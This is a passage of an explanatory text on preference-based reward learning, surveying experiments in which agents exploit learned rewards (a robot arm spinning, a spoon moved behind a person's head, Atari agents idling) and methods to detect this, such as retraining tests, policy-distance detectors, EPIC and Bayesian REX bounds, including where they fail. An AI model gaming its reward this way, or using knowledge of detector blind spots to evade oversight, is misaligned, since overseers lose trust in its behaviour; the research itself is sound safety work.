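Suppose an agent needs 500,000 steps to learn to run reasonably well. With 20,000 steps per round, it takes 25 rounds to get there, and the labeller makes 1,000 comparisons of clumsy or middling behaviour. With 160,000 steps per round, it takes about three rounds, and the labeller makes only about 120 such comparisons. The final reward may then distinguish well between fast gaits but give little guidance on getting from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needs that guidance, because it learned to run under earlier versions of the reward, but a new agent needs it from the first step.

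The Pong agents had the opposite problem, because their labels covered only early play. In both cases, the reward was poor where there were few labels.

The explanation remains a hypothesis, because McKinney and colleagues didn't test it, for example by adding clips of clumsy running to the long run's labels. They also found no significant effect of longer training in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a corner. They suggest such a simple task leaves little room for a gradual decline, because the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore and learns nothing useful.

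It is also unclear whether the HalfCheetah agents exploited their reward, because the paper gives only the true return of the retrained agents. In the three Atari games, the fitted return rose as the score fell, which shows exploitation. A low true return alone could equally mean that the new agents got stuck because the reward was too flat to guide them, and McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis is closer to this explanation. They say they don't know whether the failures in more complex tasks, such as the Atari games, have the same cause. They presented an earlier version of this work as a workshop poster, and HalfCheetah is the only robotics task in it, so how widely the result holds is an open question.

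### Two rooms and an ensemble of five

A second experiment shows more clearly how a frozen reward can mislead a new agent. McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid divided across the middle by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the lower half, the inside room. They collected 2,500 comparisons per run and used 20 random seeds.

Because the grid is small, a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward was calculated directly instead of learned by trial and error. Weak exploration or slow learning therefore can't explain a bad result.

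With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned a true return near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original agents, so its benefit was noticeable only after retraining.

The original agents typically stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside room, and the labels hardly constrained the reward there. A network may by chance give a few outside cells very high rewards, which McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions". If one of these exceeds every reward in the inside room, the best policy under the fitted reward is to go outside and stay there. Leike and colleagues mention a related hazard in larger networks. Their usual building blocks extrapolate linearly far beyond the data, so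 an extreme enough input can receive an arbitrarily large reward.

Averaging helps because the networks make different errors in cells they have hardly seen. Suppose the errors in 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 2.7 on average. If the inside room gives a reward of 2, an agent trained on a single network will usually go outside. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the largest error to about 1.2, so the agent stays inside.

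This grid is a favourable case for an ensemble. Each network's only input is which cell the agent occupies, so the reward it gives an unvisited cell depends heavily on its random starting weights, which differ across the five networks. In the running-track example, the networks can all share the same error, and averaging them would not remove it. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, and nobody knows whether an ensemble would have stopped their agents from exploiting the reward in Hero.

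Results from language models suggest that averaging reward models' scores helps but isn't reliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than one reward model. But when a quarter of the labels were wrong, choosing responses by the average score still led to exploitation, while more cautious ways of combining the scores avoided it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even quite varied ensembles don't eliminate the problem, because all their members share some failures.

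### Later uses of the test

Some fitted rewards still work when researchers reuse them. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) trained new agents on reused rewards in two simulated walking tasks. In walker-walk, the new agents typically did slightly worse than the originals. In the other task, which used a four-legged robot, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels and how the reward network had been trained.

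*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applied the test to hand-written rewards that the researchers had corrected with preference labels. New agents performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. When the researchers trained the agents for much longer than the original agents, the pandemic agent improved further, but the glucose agent got worse. The paper therefore recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps used when repairing the reward. The same result is a reason to run the test longer when looking for loopholes.

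Repeating the test also matters, because exploitation may appear in only some runs. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward network after an initial phase and kept training the agent on it. In one run, the agent's predicted return rose far above any return it could have achieved, while its true performance collapsed. This happened in only that run, so the average over all runs hardly changed.

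If a reward leads one new agent in five to exploit it, a single retraining misses the problem 80% of the time. Five retrainings catch it about 67% of the time, and ten catch it about 89% of the time. Retraining requires no new labels, but each run can take as much computing time as the original training. Ten retrainings are practical for HalfCheetah but may be impractical for a large model.

### Running the test without the true reward

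Both studies identified failures by scoring the new agent with the true reward, which is unavailable in real use. An operator without the true reward can still compare the new agent with the original one.

The easiest comparison is to score both agents' rollouts with the frozen reward, using the original agent as the reference. A much higher score for the new agent suggests a loophole or a better solution, while a much lower one suggests weak exploration or a reward that gives too little guidance early in training. McKinney and colleagues could have used this comparison to tell which kind of failure they had in HalfCheetah.

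The operator can then watch rollouts of both agents side by side. People find this easier than judging a single agent, because they only have to notice any difference in behaviour and decide which version they prefer. For example, they can easily see that one robot is circling while the other runs down the track. But watching becomes unreliable when the behaviour is unfamiliar or the difference is rare or subtle.

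Statistical methods can replace some of the human monitoring of agents. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether a program could detect harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, one that people had checked and found acceptable. The agents controlled traffic or set social distancing rules in a simulated pandemic, and trained on hand-written rewards with deliberate faults.

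The program records rollouts of the unknown policy. At regular intervals, it works out how likely each policy would be to choose each action in the situation the unknown policy has reached. One measure of the difference between these probabilities is the Hellinger distance, which for two lists of probabilities P and Q is

H = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

Suppose a car can only brake or accelerate, and the trusted policy brakes with 90% probability while the unknown policy brakes with 10% probability. The distance between them is then 0.4, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The program computes either the mean of these distances over the rollout or their range (the largest minus the smallest), and treats a high value as a warning.

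Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on 74 policies across five tasks. They had judged 38 of these policies to be problematic based on the true reward. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher value than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The detectors did so between 45% and 89% of the time, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

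The results depended heavily on the choice of detector. In the pandemic task, a detector that used the mean did no better than guessing, while one that used the range reached 88%. The faulty policy in that task imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller policy did. A difference limited to a few moments may barely change the mean but can widen the range considerably. In real use, the operator would have to choose a detector without knowing what the exploitation looks like.

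In the retraining test, the original agent would serve as the trusted policy. Two agents can do the same task well in different ways, such as with different gaits, and the distance between them doesn't show which is better. *Hodoscope* (2026) leaves that judgement to a human reviewer. Its software summarises the actions of different groups of AI agents, finds the kinds of action that are unusually common in one group, and shows the reviewer examples. An operator could do the same with rollouts of the original and retrained agents, so that reviewers spend their time on the behaviour that differs.

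Comparing the original and new agents won't reveal exploitation if both exploit the reward in the same way. If both Pong agents rally forever, their fitted returns, videos and action statistics will all match. The retraining test can show that a reward reliably produces a certain behaviour, but a person still has to judge whether that behaviour is right.

### Whether a good original agent is enough

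The retraining test may not matter to someone who only wants a robot that runs. If the original agent does its job, its owner can keep it and discard the reward. A failure in the test would then be a false alarm, because it concerns a new agent that nobody plans to use.

McKinney and colleagues accept this for an owner who needs only a passable policy in the exact environment where it trained. But they argue that a method which works only in this way has really learned a policy from preferences, with the reward as a temporary aid, rather than a reward function. They also point out that people often want to reuse the reward, for example to train an agent with a more powerful algorithm or a different network design.

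The objection is strongest when the original agent has stopped learning and its owner has checked its behaviour thoroughly. It is much weaker if training continues after the labelling stops, because the original agent is then also training on a frozen reward and may eventually find the same loophole as the new agent. The glucose agent's decline after extra training shows that an agent can behave well under a reward for a long time before learning to exploit it.

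## Reaching, feeding and scratching robots: high label accuracy, failed tasks

Testing a frozen reward by training a new agent on it takes far more computation than measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen labels that it predicts. In the hypothetical running-track example, a reward could pass this accuracy check and still train an agent to circle. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in simulated robots, using about 75 times as many comparisons per task as Christiano and colleagues used.

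### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which Tien and colleagues used to train an expert policy. They then made the expert act randomly in a share of its steps, from none to all, so that its rollouts ranged from skilled to useless. A synthetic labeller compared 324 of these rollouts in every possible pairing, for a total of 52,326 pairs.

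Tien and colleagues fitted a reward network to the labels, froze it and trained an agent on it for a million steps. They measured held-out accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other rollouts. They also trained agents on the true reward, to show what a competent agent would achieve. Agent results are averages of three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of the fitted reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
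| Success, agent trained on the fitted reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Fitted return, agent trained on the fitted reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Fitted return, agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

Adding labels helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. In Itch Scratching, success never got above about 1%. In Reacher, held-out accuracy rose with each increase in labels, but the agent's true return was much worse with the full set than with either smaller set.

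The accuracy figures are high partly because the held-out rollouts came from the same randomised expert as the labelled ones. If the six noise levels were equally common, about five in six pairs compared rollouts with different noise levels, which are often easy to rank. No pair included a rollout from an agent trained on the fitted reward, although the operator needs to know how that agent behaves.

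### How the robots earned their reward

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. The fitted reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, so the fault appeared only once the arm was spinning. In the labelled rollouts, states with high angular velocity had a slightly higher true reward, and the network learned to give a small reward for velocity.

A small error of this kind can outweigh the rest of the reward if the agent can increase the quantity without limit. Suppose the fitted reward per step is 1 for being at the target plus 0.02 per unit of velocity. If velocity stays below 5 in the labelled rollouts, the error is at most 0.1 per step and rarely changes which rollout scores higher. An arm that spins at 100 gets 2 per step from velocity alone, twice the reward for being at the target.

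In Feeding, the network penalised a signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them. Let d be the spoon's position along a line through the head, where d is 0 at the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward is −|d|, which equals d whenever the spoon is in front of the face, so a network that rewards d is correct there. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the labelled rollouts. But at d = 0.5 the true reward is −0.5 and the fitted reward is +0.5, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

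The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while holding the tip near the itch. The network had given too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints, which don't reliably show whether the robot is scratching. It had also learned a signed difference, as in Feeding.

### Ruling out weak training

Tien and colleagues scored both agents with the fitted reward to test whether the failures arose because the learning algorithm had not yet found the highest-scoring behaviour. If so, the competent agent would have scored higher, but the failing agent did in all three tasks. In Reacher, the failing agent earned 45.0 and the competent agent 3.4, a gap so large that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would choose the spinning arm practically every time.

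The learned reward and the true reward rank the two trained agents in opposite orders, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. Further training on the same learned reward would not push the agent towards the correct behaviour.

The test can also show that the reward did not cause a failure. Tien and colleagues ran the same experiment on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. With 780 labels, the agent ran much worse than the expert but scored higher on the fitted reward, 1,608 to 1,101. With 52,326 labels, the agent still ran badly, but it scored only 191 on the fitted reward against the expert's 816. In that case, good running earned a higher fitted reward, but the learning algorithm failed to find it.

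### The same comparison without the true reward

Tien and colleagues needed the true reward to train the competent agent and to establish that the other agent was failing. An operator can instead use a few recordings of the task done properly in place of the competent agent, and watch the other agent to see whether it fails. The following procedure is an inference from their experiment, and they did not test it.

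The operator scores three sets of rollouts with the frozen reward: the demonstrations, the trained agent's rollouts and some from the untrained policy. Write F for the average fitted return of each set. A useful summary is

(F agent − F untrained) / (F demonstrations − F untrained)

The arbitrary scale and zero point of a fitted reward don't affect this ratio, provided the rollouts are equally long, because it stays the same when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant or a constant is added to every step. On the running track, a robot halfway through learning has a ratio of about 0.5, while a circling robot has a ratio of 5 and needs inspecting. If the demonstrations score no higher than the untrained policy, the reward has already failed.

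The check gives a false alarm when the agent is better than the demonstrations. A person steering a robot arm by joystick may feed somebody slowly and jerkily, and an agent that feeds them smoothly deserves a higher score. The ratio can't distinguish that agent from one that holds the spoon behind the head, but a person watching a rollout can.

It can also miss a failure. With 7,140 labels in Reacher, the agent scored −12.0 on the fitted reward, only slightly above the competent agent's −14.9, but it succeeded in only 5% of its attempts. An operator who investigated only agents that "far exceed" the demonstrations could have approved this one.

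The demonstrations also have to resemble behaviour that the labels covered. They would have in Tien and colleagues' experiments, because the labelled rollouts included the expert's own. If the labels cover only an agent's early, unskilled behaviour, as in the Pong ablation, the fitted reward for a skilled demonstration is partly a guess, and the comparison could err in either direction.

### Which inputs drive the reward

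A saliency map shows which inputs affect a network's output. For a reward network, the simplest version is the gradient, or how much the reward changes when one input increases slightly. Tien and colleagues calculated it for every input at every step of a rollout by the trained agent. They also recorded how widely each input varied over the rollout, because an input with a small gradient can still change the reward a lot if its range is huge. In Reacher, the gradient for angular velocity was slightly positive, but the velocity varied enormously.

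The map for Feeding showed a positive gradient for the signed difference at nearly every step. In a correct reward, the gradient would turn negative as the spoon passed the mouth. An engineer who knew that a spoon can overshoot the mouth could spot this error without knowing the full true reward.

The method needs access to the network's weights. It also needs inputs with a clear meaning, such as positions and speeds, because individual pixels are harder to interpret. A person must still decide which gradients are wrong, so Michaud and colleagues use saliency maps to form hypotheses and test each hypothesis with hand-made inputs. In their grid world, the map showed that the reward depended on the picture after each move and hardly on the picture before it. A correct reward would need the earlier picture, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. So they guessed that the network was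 rewarding the absence of a visible goal. When they erased the goal from a picture, the network gave almost the full reward.

Saliency maps also produce false alarms. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the output of the network that relied on it became very noisy. Yet an agent trained on that noisy reward scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward, so the noisy reward was worse but still useful. The size of a change in a reward doesn't determine whether the best policy changes. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the maps may miss real faults.

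### How far the agent has moved from the labelled behaviour

In all three robot tasks, the agent earned its reward in states that the labels hardly covered. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures such a shift. If a state makes up a share p of the labelled data and a share q of the agent's behaviour, the symmetric version that Tien and colleagues used is

Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

with the sum running over all states. It is 0 when the two sets of behaviour match. If fast spinning makes up 1% of the labelled data and 90% of the agent's behaviour, and everything else counts as one other state, the divergence is about 6.

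Robots rarely repeat a state exactly, so p and q can't be estimated by counting how often each state and action appears. Tien and colleagues instead used 50 labelled rollouts and 50 of the agent's rollouts to train a classifier to tell which set a state and action came from. They then estimated ln(p / q) from the classifier's confidence. This method doesn't require the true reward or any new labels.

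The divergence was much higher in some of the failures. In Feeding, it rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when the reward network couldn't observe the food. But in one Reacher comparison, noisy labels lowered it slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7. An agent that does something new and good also moves away from its labelled data, as Christiano and colleagues' backflipping robot must have done. An operator can therefore use the divergence to judge how far to distrust the fitted reward, but not to determine whether the agent is exploiting it.

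Tien and colleagues tried to fix the problem by subtracting a multiple of the estimated divergence from the fitted reward, so that the agent would lose reward for entering unfamiliar states. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and performance got worse. They attribute this to the agent exploiting the classifier too. Because the classifier stayed frozen during training, the agent could find unfamiliar states that the classifier misclassified as familiar, much as it could exploit a frozen reward. They still think other forms of the penalty might work.

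### EPIC: the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has two steps, because two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour.

The first step removes what researchers call potential shaping. A designer might add a bonus for moving towards a goal and an equal charge for moving away. The additions cancel over any detour, so they leave the best policy unchanged. For a reward R, a move from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ that reduces the value of later rewards, EPIC computes

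C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn from chosen distributions. Any potential-based shaping in R cancels out.

The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of moves, the comparison data, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly apart from scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

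The comparison data can decide the verdict, as the running track shows. Take three straight runs with p = v = 0, 0.5 and 1. The fitted reward 0.5p + 0.5v matches the true reward p on all three. A rival reward is slightly inaccurate and gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 1, but it correctly gives circling 0. Leaving out the shaping step, the distances from the true reward are:

| Comparison data | 0.5p + 0.5v | Slightly inaccurate rival |
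|---|---|---|
| Three straight runs | 0 | 0.09 |
| The same runs and one of circling | 0.83 | 0.08 |

A single run of circling reverses the order. Tien and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in Feeding. A reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one fitted to clean labels on the data used for fitting (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced in training (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward network likewise did better than a smaller one on the fitting data and worse on the agents' behaviour.

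Gleave and colleagues' theorem explains why. It limits the true return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward to an amount proportional to D times a factor K. K depends on how much more often the best policies for the two rewards make some move than that move appears in the comparison data. If the best policy circles but the data contain no circling, no finite K exists, and the theorem sets no limit on the loss even at a distance of 0.

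They also designed a reward called Mirage to make EPIC give a misleading result. In the task, a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On data from random actions, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for an ordinary reward fitted to preferences. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which covered more of the maze, the distance was 0.397 for Mirage and 0.057 for the fitted reward. The agent trained on Mirage did far worse than the one trained on the fitted reward.

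EPIC can also misjudge learned rewards, because its shaping step pairs states at random and so evaluates the network on moves that no robot could make, such as jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) compared two rewards for Reacher, one fitted to preferences and the other directly to numerical rewards. EPIC rated the preference reward as slightly closer to the true reward, but the agent trained on it had a true return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the other agent. The paper's alternative, DARD, ordered the two correctly by using a model of the environment to choose plausible next states. DARD requires such a model, and it works poorly where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward.

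Both measures also need a second reward for comparison. Michaud and colleagues conclude that EPIC alone gives little insight without the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting several rewards with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agree. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but they may all share a mistake, as they can on the running track.

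### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and hidden food

Tien and colleagues varied the conditions of reward learning one at a time to see what made the failures worse. In Reacher, removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and angular velocities, helped a great deal, and the agent did worse the more of them they left in. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the network had misused the difference between spoon and mouth, an input that the true reward depends on.

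They also simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One made random mistakes in 10% of labels, one gave too little weight to the early part of each rollout, one chose between rollouts with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and one skipped pairs in which both rollouts were poor. Label accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance fell sharply. An agent trained on a reward with 99.5% accuracy on validation labels (unseen labels used to tune the fit) performed worse than one trained on a reward with 98.5% accuracy that had been fitted to fewer labels.

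The labeller who followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, mostly close calls. The labeller who skipped poor pairs mislabelled none, but the resulting agent was still far worse than one trained with a perfect labeller. This fits McKinney and colleagues' suspicion that a reward must be trained on comparisons of bad behaviour to guide a new agent, though Tien and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

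Hiding information about the food particles from the reward network had the largest effect. With that information, the Feeding agent succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 60% in the main experiment, so the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable. Without it, the agent succeeded in 4%, bringing the spoon close to the mouth but spilling the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without observing the food, so only the fitted reward needed this information. The labels were correct throughout, unlike in cases where the judges can't see what matters. EPIC did detect this fault on the fitting data, with a distance of 0.684 without the information and 0.165 with it.

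Itch Scratching remained difficult even with perfect labels, full information and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to identify a scratch but didn't combine them correctly. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

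Tien and colleagues also briefly tried online labelling. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten rollouts from the current agent, compared them with each other and with the original rollouts, and trained the reward and the agent a little further. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, the agents' scores recovered while labelling continued. Tien and colleagues' agent and reward had gone wrong before the new labels arrived, which may have made them harder to correct, but the experiment was too preliminary to tell.

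### Later work on confused rewards

Studies of language models disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three papers in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily train better language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes from synthetic experiments that accuracy alone can be an inadequate predictor. But scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark, strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and software keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. For training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. Best-of-N sampling only selects among the model's existing responses, so it probably departs less from familiar behaviour than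 training does.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which a misleading clue accompanies success. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If most labelled rollouts show an agent walking to the goal and stopping there, a network may reward still water instead of reaching the goal. Chen and colleagues limited poor rollouts to 10% of the data because people rarely have many recordings of damaging failures.

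In one set of 25 runs, the standard method failed six times. The proposed method, which ranks rollouts in a single order and picks the next one to rank by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the reward, failed twice. With so few runs, that difference is weak evidence. In another test, the proposed method used 300 comparisons. The standard method still failed in some runs with 900 and needed 1,500 to become as consistent. More labels could help here because the data included some rollouts in which the clue did not match the goal. Tien and colleagues' Reacher data contained few if any rollouts of a folded arm spinning at full speed, so more of the same data couldn't correct that error.

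Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, fitted rewards to camera images of a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour, so colour alone identified it. The rewards predicted between 83% and 100% of held-out labels. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 61% for pushing a cube, 46% for placing one and 17% for picking one up. For pulling a cube, it fell from 100% to 5%, so the reward favoured the wrong cube almost every time.

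Their remedy is to record a reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward network's internal representation of a rollout. The fitting procedure requires the preference to come from the part of the representation along this direction. A stricter version also pushes the reward from the rest of the representation to be equal for the two rollouts. When fitted to all four tasks together, the stricter version correctly predicted at least 96% of labels in each task after the swap, compared with 53% to 87% for joint training without reasons. The reasons were synthetic and always accurate, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or costly to collect.

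An operator could also use the swap on its own as a check. People would compare a few pairs in which a suspected clue and the intended goal disagree, and the operator would count how many of their labels the fitted reward predicts. This needs neither the true reward nor a trained agent. However, the operator would have to guess which clue to separate from the goal and find a way to produce the unusual pairs. A saliency map may suggest the clue. Repainting is enough to produce the pairs for the cubes, but for the Reacher arm somebody would first have to think of spinning it.

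## Atari policies scored under many plausible rewards

On the running track, several rewards fitted the labels equally well but assigned circling values from −10 to 10. An operator who fits a single reward sees only one of those values. Scoring the agent under many rewards that fit the labels would show that the labels don't determine circling's value, without anyone having to guess beforehand which feature the network had wrongly relied on. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) makes this computationally practical for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX.

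### From 12 ranked recordings to thousands of rewards

For each game, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of mediocre play and ranked them by the game's score, which gave 66 labelled pairs. They blanked out the score and the remaining lives on the screen.

A network first learns to summarise each moment of play as 64 numbers, called features. It trains on the recordings by predicting, for example, which action links two successive moments or how much time separates two moments. It also learns to predict the rankings. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and define the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of the features, so a list of 64 weights, w, specifies a reward function.

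The second step is to find many lists of weights that fit the labels. The posterior, the probability of a set of weights given the labels, is

P(w | labels) ∝ P(w) × ∏ exp(β w·Φ(better)) / [exp(β w·Φ(better)) + exp(β w·Φ(worse))]

The product has one factor for each labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry probability of that pair's label. Φ sums each feature over a whole recording. The constant β, here 1, sets how much to trust the labels. The prior, P(w), is the probability of the weights before seeing the labels. It excludes weights that give the worst recording a negative return and is uniform over the rest.

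A sampling program starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior probability. If a change halves the probability, the program accepts it half the time. Over many steps, it visits weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each proposal takes little arithmetic because the feature totals stay fixed, and a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Earlier Bayesian methods had to work out the best behaviour for every proposed reward, which in these games would have taken more than ten hours of training per sample.

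The third step scores a policy. The operator records 100 rollouts and averages their feature totals to get Φ(policy). The policy's return under any sampled reward is the dot product w·Φ(policy), where w is the vector of that reward's weights, so the same rollouts can be used for every sampled reward.

Finally, the operator reports the mean and 5th percentile of these returns. If the posterior is right, the true return exceeds the 5th percentile with 95% probability, so that percentile serves as a lower bound.

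### Three rewards for the running track

Suppose the features are progress p and speed v, and the sampler has produced three rewards. All three rank straight runs correctly, because p equals v on those runs and each reward's two weights have a positive sum. The agent circles, while a demonstrator runs straight to the end.

| Sampled reward | Agent (p = 0, v = 10) | Demonstrator (p = 1, v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
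| 4p + 2v | 20 | 6 |
| 3.5p + 1.5v | 15 | 5 |
| 5.8p − 0.8v | −8 | 5 |
| Mean | 9 | 5.3 |
| Lowest | −8 | 5 |

The mean favours the agent and the worst case favours the demonstrator. That reversal is the alarm. It doesn't prove that circling is bad, because two of the three rewards rate it highly, but it tells the operator that the agent's high score depends on something the labels left open. (Brown and colleagues also rescale every set of weights to the same length, which would not change either ranking here.)

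### Doing nothing in five games

Brown and colleagues tested the bound on agents of known quality. They trained an agent on each game's real score and saved it at four stages, A to D. They also included a policy that never presses a button, because it can survive for a very long time in some games and collect any small reward given at each step. This policy scored no points in any of the five games.

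| Game | Mean, doing nothing | Mean, agent D | 5th percentile, doing nothing | 5th percentile, agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 55.8 | 842.5 | 25.3 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | 526.2 | −31.7 | 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 150.5 | 3.8 | 63.8 |

In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing already ranked below all four agents by the mean, so the bound had no error to correct. In the other three games, it ranked above all four by the mean. The bound corrected this by a wide margin in Beam Rider. In Breakout, the idle policy's bound fell below those of agents B, C and D but stayed above that of A, even though A scored 1.9 points and the idle policy never releases the ball. In Seaquest, doing nothing ranked first by both the mean and the bound, so the bound gave no warning.

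Reward per step helps explain the difference. In Beam Rider, agent D averaged a fitted reward of about 0.019 per step and the idle policy only 0.001, but the idle policy lasted 34 times as long. The sampled rewards for idling ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive per step, and over almost 100,000 steps these small differences added up to a huge one. In Seaquest, agent D and the idle policy both averaged about 0.025 per step. The sampled rewards did little more than count steps, and at least 95% of them gave time a positive value. The prior may have contributed to this, since it excludes many rewards that penalize each step.

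### Long games, unfamiliar skill and other misrankings

Game length also distorted the bounds for human play. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier without shooting had a bound of 39.0, and one who deliberately missed had 29.9. A player who shot only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points but died sooner and had a bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, the three players who had scored the most points ranked highest.

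An operator can make that correction without the true reward, but equal lengths don't guarantee a correct ranking. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared two agents over 2,000 steps each, one trained on the real score and the other on the most probable sampled reward. The second agent scored 649 points to the first one's 2,135, yet it had both the higher mean (68.1 to 36.7) and the higher bound (38.1 to 19.5). It had learned behavior that its own reward scored too highly, and nearly all the other samples evidently scored the same behavior too highly. This is a harder test than the idle policy, which nobody had trained to score well. Another agent dodged back and forth between two lanes of enemy fire and scored almost nothing, and the bound correctly ranked it last.

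In Breakout, the most serious error was a false alarm. The agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, but its bound was −370.2, far below that of the idle policy. The best of the 12 recordings had scored only 32, so the labels contained no evidence about the top layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues note that the rankings were consistent with a goal of hitting only the lower layers. The alarm responds to unfamiliar behaviour, even when that behaviour is skilful.

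Acting on the bound has a similar drawback. In a small grid world in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. If it maximises the mean reward, it takes the shortcut, valued at 8.0 against 5.2 for the detour. If it maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour. This avoids the tile if it is dangerous, but makes the route needlessly long if it is safe.

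An agent's bound has to be judged against recordings of acceptable play, because a negative bound alone doesn't show that the agent is exploiting the reward. In Enduro, even a person playing well had a bound of −113.2, while one who rammed other cars had −214.3.

### What one or two more rankings changed

Brown and colleagues corrected the errors in Breakout and Seaquest with very few labels. In Breakout, they added one rollout from the skilled agent, ranked above the original 12 recordings, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. After they ran the sampler again, the skilled agent's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. In Seaquest, they needed only one 3,000-step segment of doing nothing to lower the idle policy's mean from 2,471.6 to −321.7, below all four agents.

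These repairs take little work because the features stay fixed and only the weights have to change. But the bound would not have shown that the idle rollout in Seaquest needed to be ranked. An operator could still have become suspicious by comparing the rollout with competent play, as described for the robot tasks, because its mean was more than 40 times that of agent D.

A person could replace the synthetic rankings by putting the 12 recordings in order in an afternoon, and Bayesian REX needs no further access to the true reward. However, Brown and colleagues stress that the safety of their bounds depends on the assumptions that the preferences are accurate, the sampler has explored the posterior properly, and the features are good.

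### When every sample shares the same blind spot

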